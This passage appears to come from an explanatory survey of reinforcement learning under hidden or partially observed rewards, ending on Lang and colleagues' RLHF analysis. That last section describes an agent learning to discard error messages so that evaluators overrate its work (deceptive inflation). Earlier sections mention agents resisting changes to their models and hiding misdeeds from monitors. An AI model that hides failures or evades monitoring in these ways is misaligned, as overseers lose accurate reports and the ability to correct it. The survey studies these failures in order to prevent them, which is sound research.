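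Suppose a program counts a diamond only if an uncovered part of the lens has shown it in the goal area and the agent hasn't moved the diamond since. The table compares this invented rule with a count from the latest image, assuming there is one real diamond and all four visible squares are in the goal area at the end.

| What the agent does | Reward from the latest image | Reward from the history |
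|---|---|---|
| Pushes the diamond into the goal area and looks at it | 1 | 1 |
| Tapes up four fake diamonds and goes to the goal area | 4 | 0 |
| Delivers the diamond, looks at it, then tapes up four fake diamonds and returns | 4 | 1 |

With the first program, the agent gets four times as much reward for fake diamonds as for the real one. With the second, the agent gets no extra reward for the pictures, and a reward of 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area.

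This works only because the program's author knew what visiting the picture square does. If the program treated it as an ordinary square, it would count the fake diamonds too. A complete record of actions and images is not enough without a correct account of how those actions affect the images.

### Rewarding only clear success

A full history soon becomes long and hard to interpret, so the paper follows Hibbard and considers a reward function that takes the agent's belief state as input. For example, the belief state might assign probability 0.8 to the diamond being in the goal area.

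The designer could set the reward equal to the probability that the task succeeded, or give a reward of 1 only when that probability reaches 0.95. The choice affects whether the agent looks for evidence, for example by taking a clear picture that would show whether the task succeeded.

| Reward rule | Expected reward without looking | Expected reward after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the probability of success | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
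| 1 if the probability is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The threshold rule gives the agent a reason to look but no reason to use a fake diamond. The agent would see the fake whether or not the real diamond was there, so its probability that the real one is there would stay at 0.8. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, at least 95% of rewards will follow a success.

Such a rule can work only if the agent's history can reveal success. In the grid it can, because the lens starts clean and the agent can clear it later. If pictures had covered the lens from the start and never came off, an agent that didn't know where the diamond was might never be able to confirm that it had delivered the diamond. A strict rule would then never give a reward, and a lenient one would sometimes reward failure.

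The belief state also has to represent progress on the task. Suppose the belief state is the internal state of a neural network trained to predict future images. Keeping track of the diamond can improve the network's predictions only if some possible future image would show where the diamond is. If the agent never looks at the goal area again, the network can predict future images just as well without that information.

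A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If a success and a failure leave the same record of actions and observations, the belief state will be the same in both cases, and so will any reward computed from it. For the same reason, a history-based reward function can express any task that a belief-based one can. The belief state is useful because it is shorter and contains what the agent uses to plan.

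The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance that the diamond is in the goal area. After further training, the agent's model might use the same pair to mean a 90% chance that the diamond is somewhere else. An unchanged reward function would then reward the agent for believing that it had failed. An agent that accounts for such changes when it plans may try to prevent its model from changing, even when more training would improve the model. An agent that ignores them has no reason to do this, provided its model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

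Even when all these conditions hold, the reward gives the agent no new evidence about where the diamond is, because a program computes the reward from a record the agent already has. Once the agent has taken that record into account, the reward is equally likely wherever the diamond is (a likelihood ratio of 1). An agent that doesn't know what the designer wants can still learn from the reward which outcomes count as success, but its evidence that such an outcome has happened comes from its own actions and observations.

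History-based rewards don't prevent an agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function no longer determines the reward after it is replaced. The paper therefore combines belief-based reward with an agent that judges plans by its current reward function and ignores future changes to it. Under the paper's assumptions, this agent has no incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs. The designer still has to write a reward function that detects success, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

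## A task whose result must be checked at a cost

The agent in the diamond grid could take a clear picture of the goal area with almost no effort before it claimed its reward. In other tasks, checking the result takes time or money, or damages the result itself. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents that earn a reward at every step but learn what it was only if they run an experiment.

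In one of her examples, a robot sorts balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and others are solid silver, but the robot doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can therefore see every ball and every bin and still be unable to tell whether it has sorted them correctly. To find out, it could weigh a gold ball against a silver ball of the same size on a balance. One weighing is enough for the whole job, because the robot can then tell how heavy a ball is from its colour.

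In her other, harder example, an agent that wants paperclips has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers move mechanical arms that bend scrap metal into shape, while a few mice run around inside wrecking things. The agent hears sounds from the box, but they only hint at what is happening. It can open a shutter and look through a window, but opening the shutter makes the arms move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made. To have any paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time.

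Suppose the agent tries one sequence of lever movements 50 times, opens the shutter after each try and sees a paperclip 40 times. If it then repeats the sequence with the shutter closed, it can estimate that each try has a probability of about 0.8 of producing a paperclip, but it can't tell which tries the mice have spoiled. If it hears a click after 90% of successes and 30% of failures, a click raises the probability of success from about 0.8 to about 0.92. To be certain, the agent would have to open the shutter and lose the paperclip.

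### When no experiment would help

An obvious way to model these cases is to let the reward depend on a hidden state of the world, but Kosoy shows that this allows problems that no agent could learn to solve. In a simple example, an agent pulls a left or a right lever at every step and always sees the same blank screen. Under one hypothesis, the left lever earns 1 and the right one 0, and under the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent knows that one of these hypotheses is true, and it can do no lasting damage. But both hypotheses predict a blank screen after every pull, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. The best policy under one is also the worst under the other.

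The house robot had a similar problem in its twin worlds, because a reversed sensor produced the same rewards as a working one. Here the agent receives no reward, and no action would reveal anything about the reward.

Kosoy contrasts this with Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice will probably never see the person she saves, but people in Africa have observable effects on the world, and someone could check on them. The levers are more like a case where Alice cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster and the world looks the same whether or not it exists.

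### Why expected reward hides the cost of ignorance

A designer could try to remove the hidden reward by replacing it with its expected value, given what the agent has observed so far. With even odds on the two levers, the agent would receive 0.5 for every pull. Every policy would keep the same expected total, because the expected values have the same average as the hidden rewards, so an agent that maximises expected reward would rank its policies as before.

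The replacement does change the regret, which compares the agent with one that knows the true world from the start.

| Reward used in the comparison | Agent that knows the world | Agent that doesn't | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of the hidden reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the informed agent pulls the right lever every time but still gets only 0.5, because the expected value is calculated from the uninformed agent's beliefs. An agent that pulls the wrong lever half the time then appears to have no regret, so Kosoy keeps the hidden reward in her analysis. She adds that replacing it with its expected value makes the reward function more complicated, which could make learning much slower for a general-purpose algorithm.

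### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

To exclude cases like the two levers, Kosoy defines states by what the agent could observe in them. An instrumental state consists of the probability of each observation the agent might make after each possible series of actions. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, even if a model names them differently. The two lever worlds are therefore the same instrumental state, and any reward that depends only on that state must be the same in both.

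An instrumental reward function gives each of these states a number and meets two conditions. First, a mixture of states gets the average of their rewards. If a full box is worth 1 and an empty one 0, a box that is full with probability 0.3 must be worth 0.3. Kosoy requires this because no observation can distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between a full and an empty box. Second, the function is continuous, so two states that differ only in what happens very far in the future must have nearly the same reward.

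Her first theorem is that instrumental reward functions are exactly the rewards that an experiment can estimate. An experiment is a policy that is certain to end in any environment, together with a rule that turns what the agent has seen into a number within fixed limits. For every instrumental reward function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the reward in the state where the experiment began. Conversely, the average result of any experiment is an instrumental reward function.

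The theorem excludes, for example, a reward that is 1 in a state where a warning light will eventually come on and 0 in a state where it never will. The agent sees the light if it comes on, but while it is off, the agent can never conclude that it will stay off. This reward isn't continuous, because a light that comes on after a billion steps is almost the same as one that never does, yet the first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0.

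Even with a suitable experiment, the agent may not learn whether it has succeeded. Unbiased results can each be wrong, as the surrogate rewards for the noisy channel were. The agent may also be unable to repeat the experiment and average the results, because the first attempt may change the state, as opening the shutter does.

Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's history as well as the current state. For example, a robot might have to put every ball back where it was in the morning. It can check this only if it remembers where the balls were, and if it forgets, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. She finds rewards that depend only on the current state a better model of pursuing a goal, because a reward that depends on history can make any policy optimal, even a senseless one.

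### What the cost of learning depends on

Kosoy proves a bound on regret for an agent that sees the state, like the robot with the balls, but doesn't know how the world works, and so doesn't know what each state is worth. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for an episode of random length. It then runs the experiment that estimates its reward, updates its beliefs and starts again.

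The agent can lose reward during an episode by acting on a false hypothesis, and it loses reward during an experiment because it isn't doing its work. If an experiment takes 10 steps and an episode takes 990, the agent spends 1% of its time experimenting. Longer episodes would reduce that share, but the agent would take longer to discover its mistakes.

The bound applies in the limit where the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. It depends on

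- how long the slowest experiment takes on average
- how much the agent's long-run reward can vary with the state it is in, since an experiment may leave it in a bad one
- how complicated the set of possible reward functions is.

The complexity of the world's possible dynamics appears only in a smaller term. Kosoy warns that this term could still matter in practice, because a realistic model may have an enormous number of states.

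The proof also assumes that the agent can't make an irreversible mistake, which rules out its own destruction. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. Whether the robot has succeeded depends on what happens after it stops observing. Her model assumes that observations go on forever, so the simplest way to include the robot's destruction is to have it receive a special observation at every step from then on. But then every future in which the robot is destroyed has the same observations and is the same instrumental state. The reward must therefore be the same whether the person lives or dies, so the robot has no reason to choose a sacrifice that works over one that doesn't.

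Kosoy considers treating the robot as a ghost that keeps observing the world but can no longer affect it. Its observations would then depend on whether the person survives. She thinks this is too fragile to rely on. A designer could instead allow rewards that nobody can observe and accept that the agent may never learn to do well. Kosoy also suggests an external advisor who steers the agent away from irreversible mistakes. She expects that a regret bound is possible for this design but leaves the proof to future work.

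### Paying a fixed price to see the reward

Checking is simpler when an agent can observe its reward, at a cost, without disturbing anything. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that must incur a fixed query cost c to see its reward, but receives the reward whether or not it looks.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions for T steps. One always earns 0.5. The other always earns the same amount too, but the agent doesn't know whether that is 1 (probability 0.4) or 0 (probability 0.6). If it never pays, it does best to take the first action every time, for a total of 0.5T. If it tries the second action once and pays to see the result, it can then choose the better action for the remaining steps. Its expected total is

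0.4 × T + 0.6 × 0.5 × (T − 1) − c = 0.7T − 0.3 − c

Checking the result is worthwhile if 0.2T is more than 0.3 + c, where T is the number of steps in the job and c is the cost of checking. If c is 5, the agent should check only when the job lasts at least 27 steps.

This calculation is easy because one look is enough. If the rewards vary at random, the value of the first look depends on which looks the agent will take later, and that depends on what it sees. Krueger and colleagues report that computing the long-term value of reward information is intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few actions and the environment has no changing state, so they propose and test rules of thumb. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) relate the problem to a type of model in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state, so that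 it can plan for what it will learn. They point out that checking a reward often requires human labour, since in many systems people have to supply the rewards.

### Partial monitoring

In a related theory called partial monitoring, each action has a reward that the agent may not see and produces some feedback that it does see. The table gives an invented example with a sealed box that contains either paperclips or scrap.

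| Action | Reward if paperclips | Reward if scrap | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the box unopened | 1 | −1 | none |
| Throw it away unopened | 0 | 0 | none |
| Open it | −0.5 | −0.5 | paperclips or scrap |

Throwing a box away always brings a higher reward than opening it, so opening a box is never the best action. But the agent should ship its boxes only if more than half contain paperclips, and it can't find this out without opening some.

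A problem is globally observable if the agent can estimate the difference in reward between any two actions from the feedback of all the actions together. The box problem is globally observable because the agent can open a box. A problem is locally observable, roughly, if the agent can compare two competing actions from the feedback of those actions alone. The box problem is not locally observable, because neither shipping a box nor throwing it away shows what was inside. It would be if customers reported what they received.

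The difference affects how much the agent loses while it learns. Suppose it handles T boxes and opens n of them, which adds a loss proportional to n. Its estimate of the advantage of shipping will typically be off by about 1/√n, so a wrong choice can lose about T/√n over the remaining boxes. The sum of the two losses is smallest when n is roughly T^(2/3), and the total is then about the same size. For a million boxes, both are around 10,000. If customers reported on the boxes they received, the loss would grow only with √T, which is 1,000 for a million boxes. If the agent could neither open boxes nor hear from customers, its worst-case loss would grow in proportion to T, as it does with Kosoy's two levers. These are the standard worst-case rates for problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

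The theory usually treats every round alike, so an agent can't go somewhere or pick something up in order to see its reward later. Kosoy's model and a more recent one allow such actions.

### A monitor between the agent and its reward

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the owner is out and no sensor covers the room, the robot gets no feedback. Spilling water on the floor is still just as bad, but the robot doesn't see the negative reward.

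Their model has two parts. The environment contains the robot's surroundings and produces a reward for everything it does. The monitor determines what the robot sees of that reward. It has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It can also produce a reward of its own, often a cost. At each step, the agent receives either a number for the environment reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable". Its aim is to maximise

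environment reward + monitor reward

over time, including the environment rewards that it never sees.

The symbol ⊥ means that the agent receives no number, whereas a reward of 0 means that its action earned nothing. Parisi and colleagues considered modelling the spilled water as a delayed reward that arrives when the owner comes home and finds the floor wet, but the water might dry first, or the robot might learn to spill it only where the owner won't look. In their model, the monitor doesn't affect the environment reward, so the agent can conclude that a hidden spill is just as bad as a visible one.

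The agent may still learn something from ⊥. Suppose a robot does a chore well half the time, and its owner comments on 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Silence (⊥) then follows 90% of successes and 20% of failures, so it is 4.5 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If the robot instead ignored silence and averaged the comments, it would conclude that it succeeds only 11% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.45). Later work on monitored processes usually assumes a truthful monitor, which shows the correct reward or nothing. That assumption doesn't guarantee that the visible rewards are representative, since this owner is truthful too.

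Active reinforcement learning is a special case in which the agent can always see its reward by accepting a fixed penalty each time. In the general model, a request to see the reward may fail, or the agent may first have to carry a device, press a button or wait for someone to come home. The agent can plan around these conditions, for instance by trying new ways to do a chore when its owner is home and keeping to familiar ones when it is alone.

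### A button and two coins

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a small example where standard exploration methods fail. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right end. The agent sees the reward for a coin only if it has first pushed a button that turns monitoring on, and it then loses 1 unit of reward per step while monitoring stays on. If it gives enough weight to future rewards, its best policy is to leave the button alone and collect the large coin, although it won't see the reward.

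Many algorithms explore by optimism. They start with a high estimate for every action and lower it when the reward is less than expected. Suppose the agent's estimate for each coin is 10, the left coin is 1 step away, the right one is 4 steps away, and each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth. The left coin then seems worth 9 and the right one about 6.6, so the agent goes left. It observes ⊥, which doesn't lower its estimate, so it goes left again the next time. It never pushes the button because, by its estimates, doing so would reduce its reward and bring no benefit.

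Giving the agent more rewards elsewhere doesn't help. If every empty cell had a visible penalty that grew with its distance from the large coin, the agent would still take the small coin, because that would end the penalties sooner. The agent can only learn which of the other actions is best by taking an action it knows is worse.

The algorithm that Parisi and colleagues propose separates exploring from earning. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each combined state of the environment and the monitor, and picks the combination with the lowest count, N, as a goal. After t steps, the agent heads for the goal if

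log t ÷ N

is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action that it currently thinks is best. With a threshold of 1 and a natural logarithm, an agent that has taken 1,000 steps explores until it has tried every combination at least 7 times. The logarithm grows slowly, so the agent explores less and less often but never stops completely.

The algorithm eventually finds an optimal policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent can get from any combination to any other, and each environment reward is visible in at least one state of the monitor. It did better than existing methods on small simulated tasks.

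Once the agent has learned the best policy, it walks to the large coin with monitoring off. It can infer that it has earned the reward because it sees where it is and remembers what the coin was worth there. This is the reverse of the corridor where an agent used visible rewards to work out which cell it was in. The inference also depends on the reward rule staying the same, which the standard proofs assume. If someone replaced the coin with a worthless one that looked the same, the agent would notice only on a visit with monitoring on, and those visits become increasingly rare.

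### Rewards that are rarely visible

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues developed an algorithm for cases where some rewards are hard to see and others are always hidden. The agent learns a model of both the environment and the monitor. In most episodes it follows the policy that looks best after adding a bonus for actions whose effects it is unsure of. In a few others, it tries only to see rewards it hasn't seen before.

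In those episodes, the agent needs an estimate of how likely it is to see a reward that it has never seen. If it has tried an action n times and received ⊥ every time, the algorithm sets an upper limit on the probability of seeing the reward:

1 − e^(−β/n)

The constant β determines how conservative the limit is. With β = 3, the limit is 0.26 after 10 attempts, 0.05 after 59 and 0.003 after 1,000. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so the agent can become confident that a reward is very hard to see but can't establish that it is impossible to see.

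The number of episodes the agent spends looking for unseen rewards grows only with the logarithm of the total. With a base-2 logarithm, for example, it is about 10 of the first 1,000. The researchers chose the base by hand for each environment.

They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm performs nearly as well as the best policy for the worst case on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If ρ is 0.05, the agent needs 20 attempts on average to see such a reward once, and 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If ρ is 0.01, those numbers rise to 100 and 299. They also show, for a simpler problem in which the state never changes, that no algorithm could substantially improve on this dependence on 1/ρ.

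One test used a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1 and a snake worth −10. Some other cells had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. A button turned monitoring on or off, and each step with monitoring on subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward. In one version, the agent saw all the remaining rewards while monitoring was on. In another, it saw them only 5% of the time, even with monitoring on.

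The agent learned the intended policy in both versions. It switched monitoring off if it was on at the start, avoided the snake and the hidden cells, and went to the treasure. Learning took much longer when rewards were visible only 5% of the time. In this version, an agent given a correct model of the monitor in advance needed on average 30% fewer steps. The 2024 exploration algorithm kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with random estimates of their rewards and never saw anything to correct them. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new algorithm did clearly better than the older one on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

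### Rewards that the agent can never see

The agent avoided the hidden cells because the algorithm gives every unseen reward the lowest possible value. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts, it assumes that left leads to the snake, so it goes up.

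With the values from the grid, assuming the worst earns the agent 0.9 less reward if left leads to the treasure and 10.1 more if left leads to the snake. An agent that maximised expected reward would go left only if it gave the treasure a probability above 0.92. Assuming the worst is therefore sensible here unless the agent has a strong reason to expect treasure. With a snake worth only −0.1, the threshold would be 0.18, and an agent that always assumed the worst could avoid going left even when doing so had the higher expected reward.

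In the grid experiment, the hidden cells had the lowest possible reward, as the agent assumed. The result shows that the algorithm finds the intended policy, but not how much reward the agent would lose if the hidden cells were good.

Researchers classify monitored problems by whether an agent could ever identify a best policy. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, give the definitions, which compare all the reward functions that the agent can't tell apart:

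- A problem is **solvable** if at least one policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is **unsolvable** if no policy is optimal for all of them.
- It is **hopeless** if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, for example when the agent never sees any reward.

By these definitions, a hidden reward doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. If the agent has to pass through a certain cell whatever it does, it can find the best policy without knowing what that cell is worth, though it still can't tell how much reward it has collected. In an unsolvable problem, the agent may happen to follow the best policy but can never know that it has.

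### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

The algorithms so far treat every state separately, so the agent learns nothing about one room from a reward in another. A person who had learned to water plants in the kitchen would expect the same kind of plants to need water in the bedroom. In work first released as a preprint in 2025, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network to make this kind of inference. The network learns from the visible rewards to predict all the others, and the agent learns its policy from those predictions.

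They tested it with a simulated robot in a room with eight plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. In the first experiment, it could ask for monitoring but lost 0.2 for each monitored step. The robot with the network soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible reward. The researchers compared it with two simpler designs. One treated ⊥ as 0, so watering a dry plant seemed worth 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it. That robot kept asking throughout. The other learned only from the steps where it saw its reward, and it kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

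In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water the plants in both halves and earned about the same in each. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the visible rewards would be the same if watering on the right were harmful. The robot did well because the researchers had made both halves follow the same rule, though its rewards gave it no evidence of this.

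In the third experiment, the hidden half also contained four cacti, and watering a cactus earned a reward of −1. The robot's input represented cacti differently from other plants, but the robot had never seen a reward for watering one. It watered them about as often as the other plants.

To measure such mistakes, Mohammedalamen and Bowling divide the network's average squared error on hidden rewards by its average squared error on visible ones. The ratio was 1.004 in the room without cacti and more than 2 billion in the room with them. The true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the errors on hidden rewards were probably not enormous. The ratio is so large mainly because the network predicted the visible rewards almost perfectly. A robot that checked its predictions wherever it could would have found them excellent but still been wrong about every cactus. It couldn't have calculated the ratio,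 because that requires the hidden rewards.

### Letting several networks disagree

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried to make the robot more careful with things it hadn't seen. They trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions tend to match for familiar plants but may differ for strange ones. At each stage of learning, the method draws N networks at random and improves the policy using the k that predict the worst results for it.

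For example, suppose six of ten networks predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and four predict −1. The average is 0.2, so a robot that averaged all ten predictions would water it. The five lowest predictions average −0.6, so a robot that averaged only those would leave it alone. If all ten networks predict about 1 for a familiar plant, both robots would water it.

In this experiment, the visible half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot could learn about both. The hidden half contained the same two kinds and several new ones. The table shows how many times per episode the robot watered some of them. The figures for the cautious policies are the single network's average multiplied by the ratios the researchers report.

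| Kind of plant | One network | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, visible half | 3.28 | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| Ordinary, hidden half | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| New kind A | 4.01 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| New kind B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The cautious robots watered the new kinds much less. They also watered more ordinary plants, which the researchers suggest is because a large group of networks is often more accurate than a single one. The single network watered kind A nearly as often as ordinary plants, probably because the three numbers that describe kind A (1, 0, 0) are the exact opposite of those for a cactus (0, 1, 1). The average of 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

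The experiment measures how often the robots watered the new plants, not whether the plants needed water. A cautious robot doesn't water a plant that needs it if its networks disagree about that plant. It can also water a plant that it should leave dry, because its networks all learned from the same rewards and may share an error. The robot could correct that error only by seeing the reward for watering such a plant at least once, for example if someone moved one into the half of the room where it can see its rewards.

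## An evaluator who sees only part of the work

The plant-watering robot sometimes received no reward and had to guess what the reward would have been. When a person gives the reward, the agent may receive one every time, but the person may have had to guess how well it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from people's comparisons. For example, a user may rate ChatGPT's answer without seeing the web pages it read.

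In their model, the agent sees everything that happens during a run, from start to finish. The evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then judges the log by its apparent value:

apparent value of log o = the sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the total true reward of run s, and B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to that run after seeing o. If the apparent values of two logs differ by x, the evaluator prefers the higher one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.88 for a difference of 2. This formula leaves out a factor for how consistently the evaluator chooses.

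The standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw the whole run. It therefore treats apparent value as true value, and trains the agent to produce logs that evaluators rate highly.

### A log with no error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. The reward is 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, and −5 for a failed attempt at CUDA.

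Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation leaves the same message in the log with or without that instruction. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so we give each one an additional penalty of 1.

Suppose the log ends after the drivers are installed. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and discarded the error, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, the apparent value is −2. A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4, so the agent gets a better rating by hiding it.

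The table gives the average totals for two settings. CUDA installs successfully half the time in setting 1 and one time in ten in setting 2. When the log ends after the drivers, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure in setting 1 and 0.9 in setting 2.

| After installing the drivers | True value, setting 1 | Apparent value, setting 1 | True value, setting 2 | Apparent value, setting 2 |
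|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In setting 1, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but it learns in training to discard them. With these numbers, hiding a failure improves the rating whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/6.

The evaluator in setting 2 is suspicious enough to prevent this, but it also discourages the agent from stopping after installing the drivers, which the agent should do because CUDA will probably fail. Stopping there leaves the same log as a hidden failure, and the evaluator rates that log very low. The agent therefore learns to try installing CUDA with full logging. This usually fails visibly, but it looks better to the evaluator than stopping.

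### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in setting 1 deceptive inflation. On average, the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by more than it would overestimate the best policy's, and the agent's work looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

They call the behaviour in setting 2 overjustification. The agent makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but achieves less true reward than the best policy. They compare this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would keep the adviser better informed but leave no time to discuss the next steps.

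They prove that training must produce at least one of these failures if it selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest apparent value. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It follows from the identity

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. It must therefore have a larger overestimate than the best policy (deceptive inflation) or a smaller underestimate (overjustification).

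### The same rating for success and for stopping early

In the CUDA example, the highest rating is still good evidence of success, because the log contains a success message only if CUDA is installed. A second example lacks this assurance. The agent has to install Python, for a reward of 1, and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, for a reward of 5. A failed attempt to install NumPy carries a penalty of 1. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. The agent can ask for a detailed log that records success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it and subtracts 1 if the installation succeeds.

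If the log contains only the message about Python, the agent may have installed NumPy silently or never tried. The table shows the average totals when NumPy installs successfully half the time. The optimistic evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a silent success, and the sceptical one assigns 0.1.

| After installing Python | True value | Apparent value, optimistic evaluator | Apparent value, sceptical evaluator |
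|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Try NumPy, normal log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Try NumPy, detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent learns to stop after Python if the evaluator is optimistic and will assume that NumPy is there, but it learns to produce the detailed log if the evaluator is sceptical.

The optimistic evaluator gives the short log a value of 5.5 whether or not the agent has installed NumPy. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who already knows what is in the log learns nothing more from the rating about whether NumPy is installed. The rating would be useful evidence if the evaluator had checked something outside the log, for example by trying to run a program that needs NumPy.

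An evaluator who knew the agent's policy could correct for it. If the agent always stopped after Python, the evaluator would give a silent success a probability of 0 and correctly rate the short log at 1. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator is an ideal reasoner who knows both the policy and the environment, apparent and true value are equal on average, even if the evaluator sees nothing. They consider this case unrealistic.

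### What feedback can reveal when the evaluator's beliefs are known

If the designers know exactly what the evaluator believes after each log, and use an algorithm that accounts for those beliefs, can they work out how much each run is really worth?

From the feedback, the designers learn the average value of the runs that could have produced each log, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each run is. Several sets of values may give the same averages. But the designers also know that the value of a run is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, which rules out some of these sets. If the remaining sets differ only by a constant added to every run, the designers can work out the value of every run up to that constant. Otherwise, they can't determine which set is right, even with unlimited feedback of this kind.

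In symbols, let R be the list of rewards for states. The return map Γ adds these up to give the values of runs, G = ΓR. The belief matrix B averages the values of runs to give the apparent values of logs, BG. The evaluator's choices reveal BG up to a constant. If the designers add a change G′ to the values of the runs, the choices stay the same whenever

BG′ = 0 and G′ = ΓR′ for some list of rewards R′

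The changes that meet the first condition form the kernel of B, and those that meet the second form the image of Γ. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between them the ambiguity. They prove that feedback fixes the value of every run, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

so that the only change meeting both conditions is no change at all.

In the NumPy example, this condition holds. The designers can set the value of doing nothing to 0. The evaluator can recognise a run in which the agent tries NumPy without Python and fails, worth −1, and one in which it installs Python and then fails at NumPy, worth 0. The difference shows that Python is worth 1, so stopping after Python must be worth 1 too. The optimistic evaluator values the short log at 5.5, so if x is the value of a silent success, then

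0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5

and x is 6. The designers can conclude that NumPy is worth 5, although the evaluator never knows when the agent has installed it.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The feedback therefore shows only the average value of these two outcomes. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely. The true value of CUDA is 10 in both cases, but the feedback would be the same if it were 9 with normal logging and 11 with errors discarded. In setting 1, an algorithm that settled on 9 and 11 would value normal logging at 3 and discarding errors at 3.5. The agent would again learn to discard errors, even though the algorithm modeled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

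Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with a synthetic evaluator, using two settings for each. The standard algorithm found the best policy in none of the four cases, while an algorithm that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The second algorithm failed in setting 1 of the CUDA example, where it still discarded errors. In setting 2, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers, but the researchers attribute this to luck because the ambiguity remained there too.

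Designers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops such a theory, which also covers evaluators who see the whole run but can't work out its important features.

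Another approach is to give evaluators more information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many ratings based on partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a few based on full observations, which take more effort. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who saw the agent's commands could tell the two successful outcomes apart.

### Rating advice before anyone knows the result

Someone evaluating an installation is uncertain about something that has already happened, while someone rating advice may have to predict what will happen when they follow it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such ratings teaches a chatbot to make people too optimistic.

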